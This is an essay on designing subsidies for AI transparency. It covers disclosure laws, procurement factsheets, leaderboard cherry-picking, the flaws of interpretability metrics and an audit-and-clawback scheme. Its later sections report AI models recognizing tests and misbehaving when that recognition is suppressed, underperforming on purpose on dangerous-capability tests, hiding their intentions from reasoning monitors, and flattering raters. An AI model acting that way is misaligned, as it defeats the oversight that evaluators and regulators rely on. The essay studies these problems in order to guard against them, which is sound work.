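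Honest disclosure could cost a developer far more than a penalty. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, equal to 600,000 penalties of $2,500. A developer that admits to training on copyrighted books may be giving evidence to the authors' lawyers. Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer may rationally prefer to break the disclosure law. A subsidy would face the same problem, since a tax credit of a few million dollars won't persuade a company to publish something that could cost it a billion.

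Even an honest summary may not tell people what they want to know. A novelist might want to know whether a developer used her book, but AB 2013 requires developers to state only whether their data include any copyrighted work. To find out, she would need to search the training data, and no law that Shen and colleagues examined gives her that right.

A summary is also very hard to check from outside the company. A model can store a passage without ever reproducing it, so failing to extract a book from the model doesn't prove the book was missing from its training data. Questioning a model can't reveal how much its developer paid the people who labelled the data. A regulator would need access to the data or the company's contracts to verify most of these claims.

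Shen and colleagues compare this with American food labels, which many advocates cite as a model for AI disclosure. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that 48 percent of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content, which is much easier to check than a training dataset. The agency later gave up random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court orders over misleading labels.

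### The developers' case for secrecy

Developers have serious reasons for withholding some of this information. Google gave the most detailed arguments in the 2025 Index, where it acknowledged that it had disclosed nothing publicly on 30 indicators. It argued that details about training data could help someone plant harmful material in that data, and that competitors could work out its methods by combining figures on computing power, model size and design, even if each figure seemed harmless by itself. Anthropic answered more generally, calling the information for 27 indicators proprietary.

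At the end of December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over AB 2013, arguing that the law would force it to give away trade secrets and would violate its right to free speech. A list of data sources can be valuable because a developer may have spent years finding out which sources improve a model, and a rival could use the list without paying for that work.

The argument is weaker for information that doesn't help a rival. Knowing how a company enforces its usage rules is unlikely to help a competitor build a better model, yet OpenAI's account of its enforcement got much shorter. Google and Anthropic both disclosed how they protect their models from theft, so even companies that cite security can find a safe level of detail. A company can also cite trade secrets when its real concern is a lawsuit, and outsiders can't easily tell which concern is the real one.

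A developer with a low score may still share information privately, because the Index counts only what the public can see. Some developers told the researchers in 2024 that they share considerably more with their customers. A government could also receive information in confidence. Companies would get no credit for private disclosure under a subsidy that rewarded only publication, and the subsidy might push them to publish harmless details while keeping the useful ones from everyone.

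### Factsheets written for government buyers

Public purchasing is one way governments could subsidize transparency. Unlike the Index and the two laws, it offers developers a direct commercial reward. More than 600 American public bodies belong to the GovAI Coalition, which asks companies selling AI to governments to complete a factsheet with 23 open questions. A company has to submit a factsheet to join the coalition. Officials can search the coalition's registry of factsheets for products.

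*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined what the companies wrote in 39 completed factsheets and included interviews with 19 people, 9 from companies and 10 from public bodies. Two reviewers scored each factsheet on several topics, from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3, and settled their differences by discussion. They used criteria that a civil society group had published independently.

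The companies did best at describing what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 getting full marks. 22 got the lowest score on training data. One company wrote that it had trained its model on "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet", which could describe almost any model. Another said it had trained a tool for reviewing building permits on past project files from city permit offices. This is more useful, but a city considering the tool would still need to know which cities had supplied the files, because their building rules might differ from its own.

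The answers about performance were the clearest case of surface compliance. The form includes a question on how the company measures its product's performance and what the current results are. Twenty-one companies gave no results, though 18 of them named or described a measure, such as accuracy. Others gave a number without the information needed to interpret it. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" but did not describe the test questions. No company reported a test on public data that a buyer could repeat.

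If the coalition had paid for each completed answer, most of these companies would have earned nearly the full amount. It mainly checks whether a factsheet is complete, not whether the answers are accurate or technically sound.

The interviews help explain why the answers lacked detail. Several companies saw the factsheet as advertising, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Because the factsheets are often public, a company that listed its failures would reveal them to competitors as well as customers. Some officials didn't want technical detail either. One said they cared whether a product solved the problem, not how it worked.

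Some answers lacked detail for reasons other than concealment. Most of the companies interviewed had no more than 50 employees, and many companies build their products on a larger developer's model, so they may not know what data went into it. Some companies also wanted stricter evaluation because it would set them apart from weaker competitors. The study can't show how often each reason applied, and the companies in the coalition may not be typical.

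One official described a company that gave a franker answer because it trusted the agency not to use the factsheet against it. Kuehnert and colleagues argue that factsheets work better as the start of a conversation than as a final assessment. A subsidy would make such a conversation harder, because a company has more reason to guard its answers when money depends on them. But an agency could still use a vague factsheet to decide what to ask next.

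### An outsider who saw the withheld material

Readers who see only the public version of a report usually can't tell whether the missing parts would change its conclusion. Anthropic's 2026 risk report is unusual because an outside group saw some of the missing parts. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developer didn't intend). The evaluation group METR assessed this claim in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

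METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It also doubted that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

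This doesn't show that Anthropic was gaming anything. It let METR see the material, and a company may have good reasons not to publish examples of how its monitoring failed. But a reader of the public report would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring, even if every sentence was true. Counting the topics covered or checking each published statement would not have revealed this.

### Leaderboards and the choice of which result to publish

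Developers are much more forthcoming about results that help them sell than about risks. In the 2025 Index, 12 of 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only 4 tested for risks before release and published the results at the same time. Even the results on abilities were hard to check, since only AI21 Labs and IBM provided the code and questions that outsiders would need to repeat the tests.

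Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, is a useful guide to how AI developers behave when a score is worth a lot of money. A user asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses millions of these votes to rank the models, and a high rank attracts customers, investors and press coverage.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by researchers from the AI company Cohere and several universities, found that a few large developers could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the result they liked best. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Cohere competes with the companies the paper criticizes, but that doesn't invalidate the paper's argument about selective publication.

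Choosing the best of many results raises a score even if no version is better than another. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and chance typically moves each score about 10 points up or down. The best of the 27 will score about 20 points above its true level on average. This is the regressional effect that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, but here the developer can make it larger by entering more versions. A company that can afford to test only one version gets no such advantage on average.

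LMArena, which operates the site, said the paper contained factual errors. The company argued that any developer could submit models for testing, so a developer that chose to test fewer versions was not being treated unfairly. It also defended private testing as a way for developers to find out which version people prefer.

Testing several versions and releasing the one users like best is ordinary product development, and it may give users a better model. But giving every company equal access to this testing doesn't make the published score accurate, and it favours companies that can afford to build many versions. Counting only votes cast after a model's release removes the lucky votes that helped a version get chosen, but it doesn't remove the advantage of a version that won because voters like long, flattering answers.

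The same thing could happen with a transparency test used to award subsidies. If a developer could take the test privately 27 times and submit only its best result, it would raise its score without explaining anything better, even though every number it reported was true.

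## Whether interpretability scores track real understanding

Disclosure indexes score what a developer publishes. A government could instead tie subsidies to a score of how well people understand the model's inner workings, which is closer to what it wants. Researchers use three main kinds of score, which measure how well a written description predicts the activity of one element inside the model, whether an explanation identifies the parts of the model that cause an output, and whether the model's written reasoning reveals what drove its answer.

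None of these scores is ready to determine a payment. Causal tests come closest, because researchers can check some of them against a known answer. Description scores can be high even for a model that has learned nothing. Researchers developed most of these scores to compare their own methods, and many of the problems appeared even though no one was trying to game the scores.

### How well a description predicts a feature

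A language model represents each token of text as a long list of numbers. In the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. A single number usually helps represent many unrelated things, so it means little to a reader. Researchers therefore train a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites each list as a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. The longer list typically has 73,728 entries, of which 80 to 320 are nonzero at a time. Each entry is called a *feature*, and researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognizable thing, such as legal language.

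Nobody could describe tens of thousands of features by hand, so language models do it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, scored the descriptions in three steps:

1. They picked 200 features at random and collected up to 15 passages that activated each one most strongly.
2. A language model read the passages and wrote a short description, such as "math expressions".
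3. Another language model saw the description and 100 passages, half of which activated the feature, and predicted which ones did.

The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing earns about 0.5 and a perfect description earns 1.

A developer could raise its average score by choosing which features to count. In an older version of the score, 0 means that a description has no predictive value. Suppose a developer using that version has described 1,000 features, of which 600 score 0.8 and 400 score 0.2. The average is (480 + 80) / 1,000 = 0.56. If the developer leaves out 200 of the weak features, the average rises to (480 + 40) / 800 = 0.65, although nobody understands the model any better.

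Some exclusions are reasonable. Korznikov and colleagues left out features that almost never activate, which made up 1 percent or less of the total. But a score that determined a payment would need a fixed rule for exclusions, and someone other than the developer would have to draw the sample from a complete list of features.

High scores can also mean little even when nobody has left anything out. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion numerical settings, to copies whose settings were replaced with random numbers, leaving them unable to write a sentence. They trained autoencoders on both and had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder. In many cases the random copies scored about as well as the trained models. The scores fell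 to near chance only in a control where each word got a new random code every time it appeared.

The features in the random copies mostly responded to one word or a few. A feature that responds only to "river" is easy to describe, and the description will predict its activity very well. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract ideas, but this does not raise the score. The descriptions of the random copies' features may have been accurate, but they described patterns in the text rather than anything the model had learned. A developer paid according to this score would have good reason to concentrate on its simplest features.

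In 2023, researchers had found that the score clearly separated trained single-layer models from random ones. Heap and colleagues also found a wider gap in their smallest models. This looks like Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal effect, since the score failed outside the range where people first tested it.

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and instead held parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These restricted autoencoders did almost as well as fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 on descriptions, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and 0.69 on detecting a given concept, compared with 0.72. On changing one fact in the model without disturbing others, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72.

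These close matches are due in large part to the loosest restriction, which required each feature's direction (the pattern of numbers the feature stands for) to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, where 1 is identical and 0 is unrelated. A direction can satisfy this rule and still have a similarity of 0.6 with something it has learned, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6. So the autoencoders probably learn something useful, but a description score of 0.87 doesn't show how much.

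### Noise and known answers

Other scores for autoencoders don't depend on written descriptions. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) applied eight types of measurement to more than 200 autoencoders. One design was slightly worse at reconstructing the model's original numbers but much better at keeping different concepts apart. They concluded that no single score would be meaningful, because any formula for combining the measurements would need arbitrary weights. An agency that needed one number for a tax credit would have to choose those weights, and its choice would determine which design scored highest.

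David Chanin, who helped create the benchmark, later audited it in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). He used artificial data whose true features he knew, so he could build a perfect autoencoder and see how it scored. One measurement tests whether removing a few features corrects a bias in a classifier, such as treating all doctors as men. It ranked the perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When the test removed 50 or more features, better autoencoders tended to score lower. Chanin couldn't check description scores this way, because artificial data contains no words to describe.

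He also trained sets of very similar autoencoders to see which measurements could reliably distinguish them. Only 7 of 34 could, and four of those seven measure how well an autoencoder reconstructs the original numbers, which is weak evidence of whether anyone understands them.

A developer can exploit noise in a test by running it repeatedly and reporting only the best result. Chanin ran each test five times on the same autoencoder, varying only the test's random choices. One measurement averaged 0.094, with a standard deviation of 0.021. If a developer could run that test 27 times, the number of versions Meta tried on Chatbot Arena, it could expect a best result of about 0.136, which is 45 percent above the average with no change to the autoencoder. The most reliable measurement averaged 0.800, with a standard deviation of 0.002, so the same method would add only about 0.004. It uses 113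 datasets, while the noisy one uses 2, which suggests that an agency can remove much of this problem by paying for a larger test.

### Comparing scores with practical success

A flawed score could still be useful if the features that scored well were also the ones people could use. One use is *steering*, which means changing a model's behaviour by turning a feature up or down. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoders' interpretability scores with their success at steering and found a rank correlation of about 0.30. Ignoring ties, this means that the autoencoder with the higher interpretability score was also better at steering in about 65 percent of pairs, where chance would give 50 percent. The relationship was strongest when few features were active at once and sometimes reversed when many were.

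A correlation of 0.30 might justify giving the score a small weight, but nobody in this study had a reason to inflate it. Frankel and Kartik's model implies that the weight should usually be even smaller once developers have a reason to inflate the score.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders with simpler methods on 500 concepts at a time. In the detection test, a method had to identify which passages contained a concept. In the steering test, a model answered ordinary instructions while the method pushed it to bring in the concept. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 for its use of the concept, for relevance and for fluency. A zero on any of the three ratings made the overall score zero.

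| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between average activity with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Classifier trained on labelled examples | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its existing description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

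The trained classifier was nearly the best at detection but among the worst at steering. Choosing autoencoder features with labelled examples raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. A subsidy based on detection would have rewarded both methods well, even though neither gave much control over the model.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the autoencoders' poor results came from bad descriptions. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features using the tags people put on their posts in Stack Exchange forums on subjects such as cooking and law. They kept up to 50 of the best matches between features and tags. Steering with these matches worked about as well on several forums as a standard form of fine-tuning (further training on examples), but not as well as asking the model in words.

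This shows that some features are useful, but not that the average one is. Wu and colleagues sampled their concepts from a general list, while Jørgensen and Hansen picked the most promising of roughly 131,000 features, much like the developer who leaves weak features out of the average. Selecting this way is sensible for an engineer who needs one feature that works, but it would be misleading in a claim about how much of the model anyone understands.

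### Whether an explanation names the right parts

An explanation can also identify a *circuit*, the parts of a model that produce a particular output and the connections between them. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that tests such explanations by interfering with the model. In one task, the model completes sentences about two people. If Mary and John visit a shop and John hands an apple to somebody, the model should fill in "Mary".

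Researchers test a proposed circuit by leaving its activity unchanged and replacing the activity everywhere else in the model with activity from a different sentence. If the circuit is responsible for the model's answer, the model should still score the right name, "Mary", above the wrong one. Suppose the right name scores 5 points higher than the wrong one in the intact model, 1 point higher when all the activity is replaced, and 4 points higher when everything except the circuit is replaced. The circuit's *faithfulness* is then (4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.75.

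A developer could get perfect faithfulness by naming every part of the model, which would explain nothing. The benchmark prevents this by testing circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the connections to all of them. It measures how far faithfulness is from 1 across that range, so the best possible score is 0. Random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75. For the Mary sentences in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the best methods scored 0.01, and on harder school science questions the best scored 0.18. This test clearly separates real explanations from random ones, which description scores often fail to do.

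Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit. One slow method, which tests each connection separately, had the best score for the Mary sentences in GPT-2. On the known circuit it did worse than random selection, scoring 0.28 against 0.44, where higher is better. They suggest they may have given it too few examples because it runs so slowly. Even so, doing well on one model did not mean the method would find the right parts in another.

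Another part of the benchmark tests whether researchers can find where a model stores a specific idea, such as the 1 that a person carries when adding 17 and 25. If they have found the right place, they can copy in its value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, and the model should answer 32 instead of 42. In Llama, a method trained to find the right place produced the predicted answer 54 percent of the time on average, compared with 47 percent for selecting from the model's raw numbers and 38 percent for selecting from autoencoder features. Across the tasks, Mueller and colleagues found that autoencoder features were no better than raw numbers.

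The benchmark's organizers guard against gaming by scoring entrants' uploaded explanations on private examples, some with names that appear nowhere in the public data. Developers can't prepare for the individual items in such a *held-out test*. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants to a competition later that year improved on earlier results in both parts. That probably reflects real progress, but even with private examples, researchers can tailor their methods to the benchmark's four types of task. Mueller and colleagues included two little-studied tasks partly for this reason.

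The main obstacle to paying for this score is that it covers so little. The largest model in the benchmark has 8 billion parameters, and the answer to each task is a word, a letter or a number. When testing where a model stores an idea, Mueller and colleagues also discarded every example the model got wrong, so that part of the score leaves out the answers a hospital or a regulator would most want explained.

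### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text may not include what actually decided the answer, though it can seem like the simplest form of transparency because anyone can read it.

Researchers can use hints to test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and its reasoning should mention the hint. If hints change the model's answers to 50 of 200 questions, and it mentions the hint in 20 of those 50 cases, its score is 40 percent. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found reasoning models often don't reveal that they used a hint.

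Written reasoning can still be informative. If it includes a plan to delete a file, a supervisor has good reason to intervene. But a factor's absence from the text is weak evidence that it didn't influence the model's behavior.

The hint test also covers only influences that researchers have planted. A developer could train its model to mention hints and score 100 percent while the model still left out everything else that affected its answers. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can teach the model to hide its intentions while it still misbehaves. Subsidizing reasoning that looks open would encourage developers to train this way, and could make the reasoning less useful to the people who now rely on it.

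### Judging interpretability by its use

Many researchers are dissatisfied with these scores and ask instead what an explanation allows people to do. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that the field should judge its work by the decisions it makes possible outside the field. They want researchers to name a specific action, show that it works on realistic models, and compare it with simple alternatives such as prompting. In one of their examples, researchers identified which demonstrations in a robot's training data were harming its performance, and got state-of-the-art results using only 33 percent of the data. Someone who doubts the explanation can test it by retraining the robot.

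Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. It gave autoencoders a lower priority in 2025 after disappointing results on practical tasks, and now favours projects it can test on such tasks.

Practical success would be an attractive basis for a subsidy because it resembles the gas bills in the Illinois weatherization trial. But it is also a proxy, since someone can succeed at a practical task without understanding the model, or understand the model and still fail. In AxBench, prompting was the best way to steer a model, and it reveals nothing about the model's inner workings. A government subsidy for steering would therefore go to whoever wrote the best prompts.

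Researchers can also understand an important problem in a model without being able to fix it. Konrad and colleagues cite a study of a clinical AI system in which researchers could detect information about hazards inside the model 53 percentage points more often than the model acted on it in its answers. A hospital would want to know about this gap even if nobody could yet close it, but a subsidy that paid only for improved answers would pay nothing for finding it.

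The judging can also be unreliable. Jørgensen and Hansen found cases where the language model that rates AxBench answers gave no credit for a concept that was plainly in the text. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, heavily restricted autoencoders passed a practical task, changing a fact inside a model.

Orgad and colleagues don't call for every project to produce immediate results, since some of the most useful methods grew out of exploratory work. A subsidy that paid only for finished applications would draw researchers away from exploratory work. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this shift when two tasks compete for a worker's effort and only one earns a bonus.

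Some practical tasks measure real understanding better than others. An agency could ask outsiders to predict where a model will fail, with and without the developer's explanation, and reward the developer for how much the explanation improves their predictions. A clever prompt wouldn't help a developer much on this test. The agency would still have to decide which failures to ask about, and a developer could learn to explain only those.

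### Models that recognize a test

All these tests assume that a model works the same way in a test as in ordinary use. In one study that Konrad and colleagues cite, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, had to tell records of tests from those of real use. Given one of each, it would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Other researchers have prompted or trained models to do badly on purpose in tests of dangerous abilities while performing normally elsewhere.

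A language model can learn to recognize tests during training without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognize an emissions test. Anthropic found a possible example in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model never misbehaved in one evaluation, but it misbehaved in about 8 percent of cases when researchers suppressed the internal activity that accompanied its recognition of a test. Interfering with a model can disturb other things too, so 8 percent may not be exactly how often it would misbehave if it believed the situation was real. But the original result of zero was clearly too reassuring, and researchers learned this by looking inside the model.

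A score for the model's inner workings has the same weakness. If the passages in a description test or a hint test look artificial, researchers may be measuring how the model works when it detects a test. An agency could make its tests harder to detect by drawing the material from real use, but it would need to protect users' privacy.

A model can also learn to please whoever scores it. Konrad and colleagues cite research in which training on human ratings made a model's wrong answers to difficult questions more convincing to the raters. Other research found that human raters sometimes reward a response for telling them what they want to hear, and Konrad and colleagues point out that this problem also occurs outside laboratories. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after such flattery reached the public version.

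These cases concern ordinary answers, not interpretability scores. But any score that developers use in training carries a similar risk, and a subsidy would give them a reason to train on the official one. The model could then learn to do whatever raises the score, such as mentioning every planted hint. The developer might see the score rise and honestly believe that its model had become easier to understand.

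## How to design a subsidy that resists gaming

A subsidy is harder to game when payment depends on what other people manage to do with the developer's material. The scheme below builds on that idea one design choice at a time. Its dollar figures are invented.

### What to pay for

A credit for spending on transparency is the easiest subsidy to run, but the amount spent doesn't show whether anyone understands a model better. Paying for each item disclosed encourages developers to disclose whatever is easiest.

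The scheme therefore pays for outsiders' success at a set task:

1. The developer hands over its material, such as documents, interpretability tools and records of past failures, and can't change it afterwards.
2. The agency draws new cases from real use of the model and runs the model on them to see which it gets wrong.
3. A lottery splits a pool of outside evaluators into two groups. One gets the developer's material, and the other gets only the documents the law requires.
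4. Both groups predict which cases the model got wrong, and the agency pays for the difference in accuracy.

If the group without the material is right 60 percent of the time and the group with it is right 72 percent of the time, the difference is 12 points. At $400,000 a point, the developer earns $4.8 million. Padding a model card earns nothing because it doesn't help anyone predict a failure.

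If each group makes 200 independent predictions, chance typically moves the difference by almost 5 points, worth $1.9 million. Raising that to 2,000 predictions per group reduces the noise to about 1.5 points, worth $600,000. The larger test is cheap by comparison. If a prediction takes 15 minutes and an evaluator earns $150 an hour, all 4,000 predictions cost $150,000, plus pay for reading time.

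The task used to measure transparency should be one that somebody needs to do. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that companies should publish reports to help particular readers make decisions. A model's benchmark results may help a researcher or a customer but probably mean little to an investor. An agency could begin with a hospital that has to decide which scans a model may read without a doctor.

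A developer could still game this test by giving evaluators a second AI system that predicts the model's mistakes without explaining them. Evaluators would then score well without understanding the model. To limit this, the agency could add a task in which it plants a fault in a copy of the model and asks evaluators to find and correct it. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so this task isn't enough on its own either.

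The agency should publish and pay for the two results separately. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, Issues in Science and Technology) recommends several measures over one combined score, because a combined score hides when a model improves on one measure but gets worse on another. With separate payments, a developer can still neglect one task, but the neglect is visible.

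### The rate, the baseline and the legal minimum

A pass mark gives developers little reason to exceed it, as refrigerator makers showed, so the agency should pay the same amount for every point, up to a cap. The cap is needed because the most extreme scores are the most likely to be errors. The rate should start low, both to limit what a developer can earn by gaming and because the higher bonus in the Illinois weatherization trial led to hardly any more work than the lower one.

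A steady rate also pays developers for lucky results. Useless material will seem to help about half the time, so with 2,000 predictions per group it would earn its developer about $250,000 on average. The agency can correct for this by subtracting negative results from the developer's next payment, but a developer could then leave the scheme after a bad result to avoid the deduction.

The baseline is the control group's accuracy on the same day. Measuring improvement from the previous year would tempt developers to start low, much as European carmakers inflated their starting values. But a developer can still widen the gap with the control group by publishing less. If it removes a useful guide from its website and the control group's accuracy falls from 60 to 55 percent, its payment rises by $2 million even though the public knows less. The control group should therefore get a standard pack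 of documents whose contents the law sets, and a developer that withdraws something it published for its previous model should get no payment until it restores it. Officials would have to keep a list of what each developer has published, and a new type of product may have no earlier documents for comparison.

Legal duties have to stay in force for every developer, whether or not it joins the subsidy scheme. Otherwise the companies with the most to hide could decline the money and disclose nothing. Joining also shouldn't protect a developer from lawsuits, because people harmed by its products could then go uncompensated.

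*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a voluntary arrangement in Europe that already offers companies a legal reward. A company that signs the EU's code of practice must get independent outside evaluations of its most advanced models if it can find qualified evaluators. In return, regulators presume that it complies with the AI Act. Many developers had signed by January 2026, but Meta and the Chinese developers had not.

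### Who picks and pays the auditor

An auditor runs the prediction task and checks the developer's claims. In the Gujarat trial, there was far less false reporting when a lottery assigned auditors their work and a central fund paid them, so the scheme uses both.

Forbidding payments that depend on the result isn't enough because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, an auditor may still think a favorable report will bring more work or continued access. In other industries, rules often treat a client that provides more than 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees as a threat to its independence. AI auditors may find it hard to stay below that threshold because there are few leading developers. An auditor with five equally large AI clients would get 20 percent of its fees from each.

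The central fund could get its money from taxes, a levy on developers, or insurers. Insurers have reason to want accurate audits because they pay when a risk turns out to be larger than reported. They may not care, though, about insight that doesn't affect claims. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading companies pool money in a fund and suggests that the Frontier Model Forum convene its founding members. The Forum is the developers' own industry group, so such a fund would need a separate board. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) instead proposes a new body to accredit and fund evaluators. Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular model because there is so little evidence about which works.

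A central fund also makes auditors depend on the agency, which benefits from high scores because they make its programme look successful. A separate body, such as the legislature's auditor, should therefore run back-checks, in which a second team repeats a random fifth of each auditor's work with new cases. Each auditor's later fees depend on how closely the two sets of results agree.

The scheme pays only for work that a second team can recheck, not for general opinions about how well a developer understands its model. To make work repeatable, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to write down their questions and criteria before they see any results. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. It would be modelled on the board that the US Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal.

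Back-checks could fail if both teams come from the same small circle and overlook the same problems. They also can't reveal a flawed test, because two careful teams running it will get the same misleading answer. Gasser and colleagues give the example of the Hubble Space Telescope, whose main mirror passed its tests before launch even though it was the wrong shape. The testing instruments were badly calibrated, and nobody had made an effective independent cross-check.

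### How clawback changes the arithmetic

Some claims will turn out to be false or empty, so the agency needs a way to get its money back. The simple case from economic theory shows how much this can help. The state pays $4 million for each unit of score, and the developer responds with one unit of real insight and four of cosmetic effort, so $16 million of the state's $20 million goes to cosmetic effort.

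Now suppose auditors catch a fifth of the cosmetic units, and the developer has to repay the subsidy for each one plus an equal penalty. A cosmetic unit still brings in $4 million, but the developer loses an average of $1.6 million (a fifth of $8 million) to repayments and penalties, leaving $2.4 million. The cost of the next cosmetic unit, in millions of dollars, equals the number of units so far, so the developer stops at 2.4. The state pays $4 million for each of 3.4 units (one real and 2.4 cosmetic), or $13.6 million, and recovers 0.2 × 2.4 × $8 million = $3.84 million. Its net outlay is $9.76 million before the cost of the audits, and real insight stays at one unit.

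The agency saves $10.24 million, so it gains if the audits cost less than that. The limit is lower for society as a whole, because a subsidy only moves money from taxpayers to the developer. Society gains only from the drop in wasted work, from $8 million to $2.88 million. At this rate of payment, audits that cost more than $5.12 million would waste more than they prevent.

| Cosmetic units caught | Penalty on top of repayment | Cosmetic effort | Net outlay ($ million) |
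|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4 | 20 |
| 20% | None | 3.2 | 14.24 |
| 20% | Equal to the payment | 2.4 | 9.76 |
| 20% | Three times the payment | 0.8 | 4.64 |
| 20% | Four times the payment | 0 | 4 |
| 50% | Equal to the payment | 0 | 4 |

Gaming stops being profitable when the chance of detection, multiplied by one plus the ratio of the penalty to the payment, reaches 1. With a 20 percent chance of detection, the penalty has to be four times the payment, since 0.2 × (1 + 4) = 1. At the 3 to 7 percent inspection rates in Britain's insulation schemes, it would have to be roughly 13 to 32 times the payment, even if inspectors caught all the gaming in the cases they checked.

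Audits can also justify a larger subsidy. At $8 million a unit and without audits, the state in the earlier example pays $80 million for insight worth $80 million. If audits catch a fifth of cosmetic units and the penalty for each equals the subsidy, the state pays about $39 million for the same insight.

On these figures, enormous penalties might let a government save money on audits, but they also discourage real work when auditors make mistakes. Suppose auditors wrongly reject 5 percent of the real work. If the penalty is four times the payment, the expected reward for each unit of real insight falls by a quarter, and the developer produces only 0.75 units. If the penalty equals the payment, the expected reward falls by a tenth, and the developer produces 0.9 units. Catching half of the cosmetic work with the smaller penalty therefore does less harm than catching a fifth with the larger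 one, although it requires spending more on auditors. Severe penalties may also keep honest developers out of a voluntary scheme.

All of this assumes that auditors can recognize cosmetic work when they see it. That is realistic for an invented test result or a misbooked salary, but not when a developer has moved good engineers from handling incidents to the subsidized task.

### Checks after release

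An audit describes a model on the day of the test. Developers change models often, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each certificate to name the model version and safety settings it covers, and to lapse when something important changes. Automated checks can detect some changes from outside by comparing a model's answers with a "fingerprint" taken earlier.

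The scheme pays half of the subsidy after the test and settles the rest a year later, when the agency repeats the prediction task on failures that occurred in ordinary use. Suppose the developer's material improved predictions by 12 points in the test but 4 points in the later check. The developer has received $2.4 million but earned only $1.6 million, so it repays $800,000. It pays no penalty unless somebody finds misconduct, because the material may simply have gone out of date.

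Developers hold most of the records of failures, just as carmakers build the meters that report their cars' fuel use. The agency would need complaints from customers and whistleblowers to check those records, and rules to protect users' privacy. Methods for monitoring AI after release are also immature. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 report from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which found that this monitoring lags well behind testing before release. They also describe a precedent in American medicine, where a company submits a plan for an AI device that sets out future changes and how it will validate them. An AI developer could do the same, so that a routine update wouldn't require a new audit.

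### Letting the measure expire

A test that works this year may not work in three years. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that a question best separates good models from weaker ones when it is about as hard as the leading models can handle. As models improve, old questions become too easy, and developers learn the rest. Replacing them gets more expensive because fewer people can write questions that are hard enough. Esposito and Zhang support this with pay data from a platform that hires professionals to train and test AI, where the premium over workers' usual pay was 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. These data show that hard questions cost more today, but not that the cost accelerates as models improve, which the paper assumes.

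Gasser and colleagues go further and argue that every measure decays under enough pressure, so an oversight body should plan to detect the decay. They list signs to watch for:

- scores that suddenly reach the maximum;
- top developers whose scores become almost identical;
- scores that rise while results in real use don't;
- evidence that test questions have leaked into training.

One proposal is to give each major evaluation framework an expiry date and have evaluators with different incentives review it. The evidence for this comes mostly from public benchmarks, and its proponents concede that existing institutions can't yet work this way. But the proposal suits a subsidy well, because the agency already collects the figures needed for the review. If the prediction test shows a 12-point improvement every year while the improvement on the later check falls from 10 to 7 to 3, the test is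 becoming less reliable.

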